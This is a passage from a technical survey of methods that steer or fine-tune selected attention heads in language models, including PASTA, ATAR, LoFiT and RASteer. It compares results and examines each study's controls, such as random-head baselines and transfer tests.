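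Choosing which heads to steer seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head in LLaMA-7B, performance on JSON formatting fell below that of the unsteered model. Steering more heads made the model follow the marked instruction more closely up to a point, after which the content and fluency of the answers suffered. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads, but did not compare the selected heads with random sets of the same size. Heads selected for a single task did slightly better on average than the set shared across tasks in LLaMA-7B (96.6% against 95.5%) and clearly better in GPT-J (93.3% against 85.2%).

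### Moving the emphasis during reasoning

PASTA keeps the same text marked for the whole answer, but in a long chain of reasoning, the important text changes from step to step. ATAR, which Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) introduced in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, has the model write a step of a plan, carry it out, and then write the next step. ATAR emphasises the original question while the model writes a plan step, and both the question and that step while the model carries it out.

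ATAR sets the strength of the emphasis by dividing a base strength by the model's confidence, which it measures as the harmonic mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. This mean drops sharply if even one token was unlikely. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.7 but the harmonic mean is 0.54, so the emphasis would be about 1.85 times the base.

ATAR's best-known results provide little evidence about steering attention heads, because its default version does not steer them. That version runs the model a second time with the emphasised text masked, then adjusts the scores of the possible next tokens by comparing the two runs. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 15.4 points over a prompt to think step by step. Part of such gains comes from the planning format. On T4D, a test of predicting what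 people will do given what they believe, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 26.8% to 35.3% with the format alone and to 40.0% with the emphasis added.

A smaller experiment used PASTA to steer heads in an older Llama model.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | ATAR with PASTA | ATAR without heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.2% | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 57.6% | 60.4% | 59.8% |
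| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.7% | 33.7% | 35.0% |

Zhang, Tian and Zhang followed PASTA's original setup, so they probably selected the heads using its four tasks. If so, none of the three benchmarks was used to select the heads, and gains of two to three points would suggest far transfer. But the comparison doesn't include the planning format without steering, so the format could account for all of the gain. The AQuA scores are also only a little above the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions.

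The ablations of the default version support moving the emphasis. On AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.5% with the full method, 53.1% with the planning format and no emphasis, 48.0% with a fixed emphasis on the question, and 40.9% with emphasis on only the current step.

### Linking rule names to rules

For some problems, the layout of the prompt shows which tokens belong together. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses prompts that number every rule in a logic puzzle, so "Rule14" might stand for "If something is round then it is red". Worked solutions in the prompt cite the rules by number. A citation may come long after the rule, and the model may fail to connect the two.

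While the model reads the prompt, Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI) raises the attention scores between a rule's name and its own text, and blocks attention between the name and the text of other rules. It selects 7% to 20% of the heads by the shape of their attention, without needing correct answers. A head qualifies if more than 30% of its strong links continue along a diagonal, meaning that when one token attends strongly to a position, the next token attends strongly to the next position. Heads that copy a passage have this pattern, as do heads in which each token attends mostly to itself.

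The gains are small, so the table gives them as the change in the number of correct answers when Nguyen and colleagues added AAI to the same prompt.

| Dataset (number of questions) | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-2-32B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (600) | +17 | +15 | 0 |
| ProntoQA (500) | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Logical Deduction (300) | +5 | +9 | +2 |
| FOLIO (204) | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | +6 | +1 | +2 |

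The first four datasets test logical reasoning. Only the two gains on ProofWriter, and perhaps OLMo-2's gain on Logical Deduction, look clearly larger than chance. GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, would be the test of far transfer, but the gains there are all below half a percentage point.

AAI needs less refitting than PASTA because it uses no labelled profiling data and keeps the same default settings throughout. However, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a separate prompt with worked examples for each dataset, and the prompt determines what AAI can link. The results therefore show that AAI works on several datasets when someone writes a suitable prompt for each. The choice of heads may not matter much. In the ablation, reweighting every head also improved accuracy on both datasets for the two 32B models, although the selected heads gave steadier gains across models.

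### Boosting tokens the heads already favour

Self-targeted Internal Attention Boosting (SIAB) works without marked text. Tang, Wan and colleagues designed it in *Emotion is not External Knowledge* (2026) for recognising emotions in conversation, where the evidence may be spread over several turns. They first use activation patching on 600 pairs of short texts, such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten". A head becomes a candidate if restoring its output from one version recovers more than 5% of the difference in the predicted emotion. They then keep the candidates that focus most on meaningful words in 200 ordinary dialogues, without using the emotion labels. This leaves 4 heads in Gemma3-4B, 10 in Qwen3-4B and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B.

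When the model is about to answer, SIAB takes the 30% of meaningful words that each head attends to most and adds a bias of 6 to 10 to their scores before the softmax. This multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by about 400 to 22,000. The head's relative weights among these words stay the same, and everything else gets almost no weight.

Tang and colleagues set the bias and the number of heads on development data from ECC, a dataset of multi-turn dialogues with ten emotion labels. They then used the same heads and settings on GoEmotions, which has short Reddit comments and 27 emotion labels. On GoEmotions they tuned only the rule for turning scores into labels, using the unsteered model. GoEmotions is therefore a fairly clean test of near transfer. It also covers many new emotions, since only 6 of its 27 labels appear in the sentence pairs used to find the heads.

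The next table gives the change in macro-F1 on GoEmotions, in points. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that counts every emotion equally, however rare.

| Model | SIAB | Random heads | PASTA, heads from ECC | PASTA, heads from GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | +3.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.3 | −1.9 | −7.2 | +1.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals for SIAB's gains all lie above one point. The random-head figures are averages over 20 sets of heads from the same layers, and the bias strength was tuned for them too, so the gains depend on which heads SIAB boosts. On ECC itself, SIAB gained 2.8 to 7.7 points.

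The PASTA columns are a harder test of head transfer than the one in the original paper, and PASTA does badly on it. Steering heads profiled on ECC raised scores on ECC by 3 to 8 points but did not improve them on GoEmotions, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score there sharply. Using only the heads that did well on both datasets avoided the drop, but raised GoEmotions scores by at most 2 points. Both datasets test emotion recognition, so useful heads can fail to carry over even between two tests of the same ability.

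Prompting with worked examples gets similar results to SIAB. On GoEmotions, a prompt with 15 examples raised Gemma3-4B's score by 3.4 points, about as much as SIAB did. On ECC, a prompt with ten examples beat SIAB in two of the three models. Adding SIAB to these prompts raised scores by a further 0.7 to 4.6 points in every case. So SIAB seems mostly to elicit an ability that examples also elicit, but their effects do not fully overlap. Tang and colleagues tested the heads only on emotion tasks.

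### Knowing which tokens matter

All of these methods need some way to tell which tokens the model should attend to, and that information can help a lot even without steering. Someone who marks the new fact in PASTA's fourth task has already decided that the model should use it and ignore the old one. A fair prompt baseline would give the unsteered model the same hint in words. Zhang and colleagues tried putting asterisks or quotation marks around the marked text, but this was a weak hint. On JSON formatting, the asterisks cut LLaMA-7B's share of valid answers from 60.0% to 18.6%.

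*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces AutoPASTA, a follow-up to PASTA that doesn't need a human to mark the text. The model reads a question and a passage and writes the sentence that best supports an answer. A small second model finds the closest match in the passage, and PASTA emphasises that sentence while the first model answers. The paper also makes a better comparison, because its baseline adds the chosen sentence to the prompt and so has the same hint. Averaged over two question-answering datasets, AutoPASTA beat this baseline by 9.0 points with Llama-3-70B, which suggests that redirecting the heads helps more than the hint alone.

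For computer code, software can supply the marks. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses program slices, the parts of a program that affect a particular result, and steers about a quarter of the heads in each chosen layer. Other methods, such as SEKA, have less overhead than PASTA but still need the user to mark the text. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which edits the key vectors of marked tokens before the model computes attention. It adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

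SIAB relies on the heads' own attention, so it fails when that attention is on the wrong words. When SIAB corrected a mistake, 77% of the selected heads' attention to emotion words had been on words that matched the right answer, compared with 66% when the mistake remained. Doubling the bias fixed at most 4.5% of the remaining mistakes in any model, since it mostly amplified the same misplaced attention.

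Many mistakes have causes other than overlooked text. Zhang, Tian and Zhang examined 300 wrong answers from ATAR and attributed 42% to faulty reasoning and 21.5% to calculation errors. Every token matters in a sum like "47 + 38 =", so marking some of them would not help a model that cannot carry the one.

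## Training small changes to selected heads

ITI computes its shift by subtracting one average from another. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) also adds a fixed vector to each of a few heads, but uses training to find both the heads and the vectors. The paper t tested the method on Llama 2 and Gemma, which are now old models, but it is still useful because its controls separate the effect of training from the effect of the choice of heads.

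### Two rounds of training

The first round selects heads by training scaling factors, but each head gets a scaling vector A instead of a single multiplier. The vector has one entry for each number in the head output:

zₕ → (1 + Aₕ) ⊙ zₕ

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the toy head's scaling vector ends up as (0.5, −0.2), its output changes from (4, 3) to (6, 2.4). A head's score is the length of its scaling vector, which is about 0.54 for the toy head. LoFiT keeps the 3% of heads with the highest scores, which is 16 heads in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B. It then discards the scaling vectors.

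The second round uses the same examples to train an offset v for each remaining head:

zₕ → zₕ + vₕ

An offset of (−1, 2) would move the toy head's output from (4, 3) to (3, 5). The method needs no α, because training also sets the offset's length. As with ITI, the steered heads in a layer together add one constant vector to the residual stream. However, training adjusts all the offsets at once, so it can fit those in later layers to the changes made in earlier ones, which ITI can't do.

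Yin and colleagues also tried training offsets in the first round and selecting the heads with the longest offsets, but this worked less well. They suspect that scaling is less prone to overfitting because it only strengthens or weakens what a head already produces.

LoFiT used small training sets, with 326 questions from TruthfulQA, 134 from MQuAKE and 300 from CLUTRR, plus 82, 95 and 450 for validation. Its MQuAKE questions begin by asking the model to imagine that some fact is different. For TruthfulQA, training teaches the model to prefer a true answer over a false answer to the same question. For the other two datasets, training makes the correct answer more likely.

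### Results on the three tasks

The table gives results for Llama 2-7B on unseen questions from the same datasets. The TruthfulQA column shows multiple-choice accuracy, and the other two show exact matches. Representation engineering, the third method, computes a vector from contrasting prompts and adds it to a whole layer.

| Method | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.4% | 18.9% | 64.7% |
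| ITI | 33.4% | 34.5% | 68.2% |
| Representation engineering | 46.8% | 37.9% | 66.2% |
| LoFiT | 58.1% | 73.4% | 89.7% |

Yin and colleagues also average these scores with a second TruthfulQA measure. LoFiT raises that average from 38.8% to 74.3% for Llama 2-7B, from 40.8% to 74.0% for Gemma-7B, and from 40.9% to 74.6% for Llama 2-13B.

LoFiT also did better than ITI on written answers to TruthfulQA, as judged by GPT-4. LoFiT raised Llama 2-7B's share of truthful answers from 35.7% to 67.2%, while the share of informative answers fell from 92.7% to 87.5%. With ITI, 52.3% of answers were truthful and 81.4% were informative.

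The unsteered models saw no solved examples, though, and the comparison has no few-shot baseline, so some of the gain could come from learning what kind of answer each test expects. When Yin and colleagues multiplied the CLUTRR offsets by the unembedding matrix, several favoured words such as "cousin", "father" and "uncle", which hints at this. A constant push towards family words would help a model answer in the right form, but it can't help the model identify the correct relative in a particular story.

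LoFiT's closest competitor is LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA trains two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix it changes, and adds their product to that matrix. With 10% of the heads, LoFiT trains about 12,000 offset values in Llama 2-7B, while LoRA trains 4.2 million parameters. LoFiT's average score was 1.5 points higher than LoRA's on that model, 0.5 higher on Llama 2-13B and 1.2 lower on Gemma-7B. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 2-7B's score rose from 36.7% to 52.3% with LoFiT and to 56.7% with LoRA.

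*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) merges the two rounds by learning which components to edit at the same time as the offsets and multipliers. *Focusing on Language* (2025) trains only 20 numbers, which adjust the strength of heads tied to particular languages, and improves accuracy on XQuAD, a multilingual question-answering test.

### The same training on random heads

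To test how much the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues trained offsets for the same number of randomly chosen heads. They also tried the heads that ITI's probes select. The next table shows the results, averaged over the three models.

| Task | No change | Random heads | ITI's heads | LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| MQuAKE | 22.5% | 68.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
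| CLUTRR | 63.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| Average | 38.5% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 73.4% |

Training offsets on random heads improves results by 31 points, and choosing the heads with LoFiT adds another 4. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement therefore does not depend on LoFiT's choice of heads.

The choice of heads matters most on TruthfulQA, where the gain over random heads ranges from 11.5 points in Llama 2-7B to 2.4 in Llama 2-13B. On CLUTRR it makes almost no difference, and random heads beat LoFiT's in the largest model. The paper doesn't report the spread between random sets, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. The random baseline is still fairly demanding, because Yin and colleagues tried several ways of drawing random heads, including an equal number from each layer, and kept the one that scored best.

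Training also explains most of LoFiT's advantage over ITI. With the heads chosen by ITI's probes, Llama 2-7B averages 45.4% over the three tasks when ITI's formula sets the offsets and 72.5% when the offsets are trained. Training offsets on LoFiT's own heads instead raises the average to 73.7%.

These results agree with Wang and Veitch's finding that random heads work about as well as probed ones once the edits are trained. A possible reason is that training can freely set every number in a head's offset vₕ (128 of them in Llama 2-7B). The offset enters the residual stream as Oₕvₕ, so almost any head offers many useful directions. ITI can only use an existing difference between a head's outputs on true and false answers, so it depends much more on finding the right head.

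The choice of heads seems to matter more in a newer experiment. In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of 10% of the heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the heads whose weights changed most in a trial of 20 training steps on 100 examples. The table shows averages across the three models, using the full training data.

| Task | No change | Random heads | Chosen heads |
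|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.9 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| DialogSum (summaries) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| BioInstruct (biomedicine) | 14.1 | 33.8 | 40.9 |

Training random heads achieves about 70% of the gain on summaries and biomedical answers, but only a third on GSM8K. The score for those two tasks measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by picking up the references' style. GSM8K counts only correct final answers. Perhaps training almost any set of heads can teach a style, while improving at mathematics depends more on choosing the right heads. LoFiT averaged 53.3 over the three tasks in this experiment, compared with 46.6 for random heads and 56.2 for the chosen ones.

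### Heads borrowed from another task

Yin and colleagues also tried swapping heads between tasks. For example, they might take the heads that LoFiT selects for CLUTRR and train new offsets for them on TruthfulQA. Because the offsets are refitted to the new task, the experiment tests only whether the choice of heads carries over.

Heads selected for other tasks mostly do not transfer to TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, where each task's own heads did better than borrowed ones in all three models. Using borrowed heads lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B they could be worse than random heads. On CLUTRR, borrowed heads did about as well as the task's own, which is expected because random heads also do well on it.

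Repeating the selection on the same task with a different random seed gives nearly the same heads. The sets for different tasks share less than a third of their heads, which is still more than expected by chance. The differences between sets may not reflect separate abilities, because TruthfulQA also differs from the other two tasks in its training objective and answer format, and either could change which heads are useful.

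### Outside the training data

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a finished set of offsets helps on other datasets, which swapping heads does not show. They trained the offsets for Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, then ran the model without further training on the three datasets that Li and colleagues had used for ITI.

| Dataset | No change | ITI | LoRA | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (in-domain) | 33.7% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 54.5% |
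| TriviaQA | 76.5% | 72.7% | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Natural Questions | 62.9% | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| MMLU | 40.3% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 40.5% |

LoFiT averages 60.5% over the last three rows, against 60.0% for the unchanged model and 58.8% for LoRA. Most of LoFiT's lead over LoRA therefore comes from LoRA lowering the model's score. LoFiT passes the side-effect test, but the only sign of transfer is a gain of 1.5 points on Natural Questions, for which the paper gives no margin of error.

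TriviaQA and Natural Questions improved very little compared with the 21-point gain on TruthfulQA. If the offsets had made the model generally better at preferring true answers to false ones, both scores should have risen more, since both tests measure that ability. The offsets probably capture something narrower, such as which popular misconceptions TruthfulQA covers or how its true answers are worded.

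ITI did even worse, lowering all three scores by two to four points, although Li and colleagues had found gains on the same datasets with the original LLaMA-7B.

Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT generalises better because it changes so few parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because ITI also adds just one vector to each of a small number of heads, and it did the most damage. Yin and colleagues did not test randomly chosen heads on these datasets, so it is unclear whether the choice of heads helped. They also tested only offsets trained on TruthfulQA, which leaves open whether the much larger gains on MQuAKE and CLUTRR would carry over to other reasoning tasks.

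Training the heads' weights can do more harm than adding offsets. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on general conversations, its MMLU score fell from 74.2% to 67.5% even though they trained only a few chosen heads. It fell further with LoRA, to 63.1%, and when they trained the whole model, to 56.3%.

### Tuning only the arithmetic heads

LoFiT finds its heads by training. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead looked for heads that the model already uses to do arithmetic. They gave LLaMA2-7B prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", and altered versions that replaced "plus" with a word like "nothing". They then copied each head's output from the altered prompt into the model's run on the original, a form of activation patching. Patching a few of the heads had a far larger effect than patching the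 rest. For example, patching one head in layer 12 lowered the logit of the correct answer by 14%.

Most of these heads attend to the numbers or to the operator. Removing them cut accuracy on the sums by around 70%, while removing random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K, which has harder problems, six of the top ten heads were the same.

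They then trained the weights of the top 32 heads on the combined training data from four mathematics datasets. This changes about 67 million parameters, which is roughly 1% of the model and thousands of times as many as LoFiT's offsets contain.

| Test (LLaMA2-7B) | No change | Whole model trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| AddSub | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
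| SingleEq | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| SVAMP | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

All four mathematics gains are in-domain, because the training data included examples from each dataset. MMLU and CSQA, another question-answering test, were not part of the training, and neither score changed by more than half a point. The pattern is the same for the larger LLaMA2-13B. Training the heads therefore avoided the side effects of training the whole model, but the results show no sign of transfer to other abilities.

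Limiting training to the heads may explain the lack of side effects. When the researchers also trained the MLPs in every layer, the GSM8K score rose further to 29.2%, but the MMLU score dropped to 43.9%.

It is harder to say whether the gain came from training the arithmetic heads in particular. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried removing random heads but not training them. Their removal test shows that the model needs the arithmetic heads to do sums, but not that these are the best heads to train. Training only the top 8 heads raised GSM8K accuracy to 25.4%, most of the gain from training 32. Given LoFiT's results, training 32 random heads could plausibly also work fairly well.

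### Choosing training data with the help of heads

Heads can also help improve a model without being the part that changes. In *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use them to pick training examples. They define five abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, and represent each with one or two datasets. They rank the heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, and keep the top 16 for each ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the selected heads belong to only one ability.

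The researchers then assign one or two abilities to each subject in MMLU, such as mathematical and scientific reasoning for college physics. They run a few solved physics questions through the model, record the outputs of the 32 heads that match those abilities, and look for training examples that produce similar outputs. They use LoRA to train the model on the best matches for all the subjects, which make up 5% of a large general collection.

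The next table compares this with a random 5% and with LESS, an earlier method that selects examples by their effect on the model's gradients.

| Model and test | Random data | LESS | Data chosen by heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 46.5% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 38.9% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.4% | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 61.9% | 66.2% | 70.2% |

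The test questions are new to the model, but the tests are not fully held out because the method uses solved examples from the same benchmarks to guide the selection. A gain therefore shows that the method can find useful data for a known target, but not that training for one ability improved another.

The selected heads account for less than half of the gain over random data in LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score. When Zhao and colleagues matched examples using the model's final hidden state instead of the head outputs, the score was 49.3%, 2.8 points above random data. Using the selected heads added another 1.9 points. They did not test the outputs of random heads, which might also match examples better than the final hidden state does.

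Chen and colleagues found a benefit of about the same size. They score training examples partly by how much attention the chosen heads give them, and compare this with Data Whisperer, a similar method that uses attention from the whole model. After full training on the selected tenth of the data, the average score was 50.6 with the chosen heads and 48.7 with Data Whisperer. *AIR* instead disables the heads that matter for reasoning and favours the training examples on which the weakened model does much worse than the intact one.

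## Turning up the heads that already give the right answer

Rai and colleagues' method, RASteer, multiplies the outputs of a few attention heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0. It selects heads that already favour the right answer on a task where the model as a whole often gives the wrong one. The method needs no training and no steering direction.

### How a reliable head gets outvoted

The task is to finish a line of Python code such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing brackets. All seven models in the study have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to pick one token out of four. Rai and colleagues treat each number of brackets as a separate sub-task. Every model is almost perfect at closing one or two brackets, but many fail at three or four.

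| Model, without steering | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to see which of the four tokens each head promotes most. In CodeLlama-7b, head 0 in layer 30 promotes the right token on almost every prompt in all four sub-tasks. This head does better than the whole model, which averages 96%. It is also the only one of the 1,024 heads accurate on more than two sub-tasks. Six others reach at least 70% accuracy on two sub-tasks, and 27 do so on only one.

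In an earlier study of CodeLlama by the same group, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) describe one of the unreliable heads. They found that head 24 in layer 27 attends to much the same text as the reliable head, the innermost function call that is still open, but always favours two closing brackets. This helps when two is the right answer and hurts when the answer is three or four.

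According to Rai and colleagues, the model makes a mistake when unreliable components like this one together outweigh the reliable ones. The invented example below shows the scores each part of a model adds when the right answer is three brackets.

| Component | Score for "))" | Score for ")))" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Head that always favours two | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the model | 2.0 | 0.5 |
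| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Total with the reliable head × 1.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The unsteered model closes two brackets because "))" leads by one point. Multiplying the reliable head by 1.5 raises its score for "))" to 1.5 and its score for the right token to 6.0, which puts the right token ahead by half a point.

More generally, the reliable head favours the right token by 3 points, and everything else favours the wrong one by 4. If α is the multiplier, the right token's lead is

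3α − 4

which is positive once α is above 1.33. If everything else favoured the wrong token by 7 points, even a multiplier of 2 would be too small, and the experimenter would have to amplify other heads as well. The sum ignores how later layers respond to the amplified output. Rai and colleagues list the assumption of simple addition among their method's limits, because some components may work by suppressing others.

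### Ranking the heads

RASteer ranks heads by the number of sub-tasks on which they are at least 70% accurate, and breaks ties by their F1 score averaged over the sub-tasks.

The F1 score combines recall and precision. Here a head promotes a token if it gives that token at least half the score of its own top-scoring token. Suppose that 100 prompts need ")))" and 100 need something else, and that a head promotes ")))" on 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Its recall is 90/100, or 0.9, and its precision is 90/150, or 0.6. The F1 score is

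2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72

A head that promotes "))" on every prompt, and no other bracket token, has an F1 score of 0.67 for two brackets and 0 for the rest, which averages only 0.17. It therefore does poorly on both parts of the ranking.

Rai and colleagues found no heads with high precision. Even useful heads tend to raise some wrong tokens along with the right one, and the model depends on the right token getting the larger total. Ranking heads by recall alone worked better than by precision alone, and ranking them by F1 worked best.

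Rai and colleagues use the same heads and multiplier for every prompt and at every token, whatever the sub-task. They choose the multiplier for each model on a separate development set.

Using one setting for all four sub-tasks rules out gains that come simply from making one answer more likely. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a gain that was mostly of this kind in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Their version of Llama-3.2-1B never recognised a contradiction, such as the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". Adding a steering vector to a late layer raised its accuracy on these cases from 0% to 100%. But on rules the model already handled, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too.

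A constant preference for ")))" would similarly raise accuracy on the three-bracket prompts but lower it on the others. RASteer avoids this on its own test set, where accuracy on one- and two-bracket prompts stays almost perfect. Scaling up a reliable head can avoid the problem because the head favours different tokens on different prompts.

### From 0% to about 100%

GPT-2 XL got none of the three- or four-bracket prompts right. Amplifying its ten highest-ranked heads raised its accuracy on both to about 100%, and five heads were enough for three brackets. Ten heads were also enough for four brackets in the other large models. With 60 heads amplified, all seven models reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets.

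Rai and colleagues could not explain this failure. GPT-2 Small has only one head that is accurate on four brackets, but so does GPT-2 Medium, where RASteer works. The 60 highest-ranked heads also have similar F1 scores in the two models. But neither comparison measures how far ahead the wrong token is. In the toy example, the same reliable head can overcome a lead of 4 points but not 7.

RASteer can also amplify neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, but this helped little. Steering 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL had no effect on three-bracket prompts. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Changing the number's sign reverses the vector, so a neuron can promote only one group of tokens or the opposite group. One neuron in CodeLlama promotes ")" when its number is negative, and both ")))" and "))))" when it is positive. Amplifying it on a four-bracket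 prompt therefore strengthens the wrong answer ")))" as well as the right one.

The jump from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it looks, because the prompts within a sub-task differ only in a three-digit number. The right token probably scores below the model's choice by a similar amount on all of them, so a modest change in the scores can change nearly every answer at once. This might also be why GPT-2 XL scores 0% on three brackets when the smaller GPT-2 Medium scores 93%.

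The 150 test prompts for each sub-task are therefore a very narrow in-domain test. Rai and colleagues warn that the synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness. The prompts in the earlier study would have tested near transfer better, since they include lists and sets as well as strings, and up to 12 open brackets. On that study's three-bracket prompts, CodeLlama's accuracy was 76.2%, and all the mistakes were on lines with nine to eleven open brackets. It is unclear whether RASteer's reliable heads would still be reliable on lines like these.

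The study also has no random-head control. This matters most for Pythia-6.9b, where two sets of four heads with no head in common each raised accuracy on four brackets from 83% to about 100%. Because the model started at such high accuracy, many other sets might have worked too. The evidence that the choice of heads matters is better for the smaller models, where another selection method failed.

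### Heads that a task needs but that do harm when amplified

The other method uses activation patching to find a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task. It ranks heads by how much patching them changes the answer. Amplifying the top-ranked heads worked about as well as RASteer in the models with more than a billion parameters. On the four-bracket task, however, amplifying even 60 heads did not help GPT-2 Small, Medium or Large.

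Part of the reason may be that patching needs prompts the model gets right. These three models got no four-bracket prompts right, so their rankings came only from the easier sub-tasks. GPT-2 XL had the same limitation and still improved, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Rai and colleagues suspected that amplifying some of the circuit's heads was harmful. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on four brackets was about 100% when they amplified RASteer's top ten heads. It fell to 4% when they also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier tokens in the prompt, and to almost zero when they added ten such heads. These added heads matter to the task, but they only pass information to later parts of the model and don't write directly to the output.

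The number of heads is not the problem, because the same model can reach about 100% with 60 of RASteer's heads. A more likely reason is that later components depend on the size of their inputs. If an early head recorded the number of open brackets as the length of a vector, multiplying its output by 1.5 would turn a 2 into a 3, and even a perfectly reliable later head would then promote the wrong token. Amplifying a head that writes directly to the output is more predictable, because it mostly strengthens the head's existing effect on token scores.

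Amplifying a head doesn't always improve a model's performance on a task, even when activation patching and ablation show that the model needs that head. The result on GPT-2 Medium is clear evidence of this, although Rai and colleagues did not try adding five arbitrary heads for comparison. Some circuit heads can still be good choices. In CodeLlama, three heads appeared in the top five of both rankings, and amplifying only those three was enough to reach about 100%.

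The gain from amplifying important heads can be small, even when doing so is safe. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) reports an experiment on two heads in Llama-3.2-1B that help the model learn from examples in the prompt. Disabling both lowered average accuracy on four datasets from 70.7% to 66.8%, but doubling their outputs raised it only to 71.7%.

### The same heads on general coding

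Rai and colleagues reused the top 20 heads from the bracket task in a test on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. The GPT-2 models solve none of these problems, so the test covers only the other three models.

| Model | No steering | 20 bracket heads amplified | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | 50 to 49 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | 19 to 28 |
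| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | 17 to 18 |

A change of one problem is negligible for CodeLlama and Pythia, so both models pass the side-effect test, although 164 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of two or three points. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered each model's score by 1 to 1.5 points, or about two problems.

Llama 2's gain of nine problems might be real transfer. Llama 2 also had the most to gain, since it closed four brackets correctly only 1% of the time before steering, compared with more than 80% for the other two models. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction, but the paper gives only the totals. If steering fixed nine problems and broke none, the gain would be very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004), but if it fixed 15 and broke six, chance would be a reasonable explanation (p ≈ 0.08). Twenty was also the best of several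 numbers of heads for Llama 2, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would in a fresh test.

It would help to know whether the unsteered answers to those nine problems had unbalanced brackets. If they did, the heads were doing the same job in more realistic code, which would be near transfer. The result would be more surprising if the original answers had correct brackets but faulty logic. It also isn't clear that the intervention was unchanged, because the paper gives the multiplier for this test only as a range from 1.1 to 2.0.

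### New heads for arithmetic

For arithmetic, Rai and colleagues used prompts with two whole numbers and one of the four basic operations. They ranked the heads again, this time by recall on 750 arithmetic training examples, and amplified the top 30. The third model in the paper's table is labeled "GPT-3 8b", but the paper's list of models indicates that it is Llama-3 8B.

| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9b | Llama-3 8B |
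|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.00% → 0.00% | 25.41% → 31.66% | 82.33% → 84.33% |
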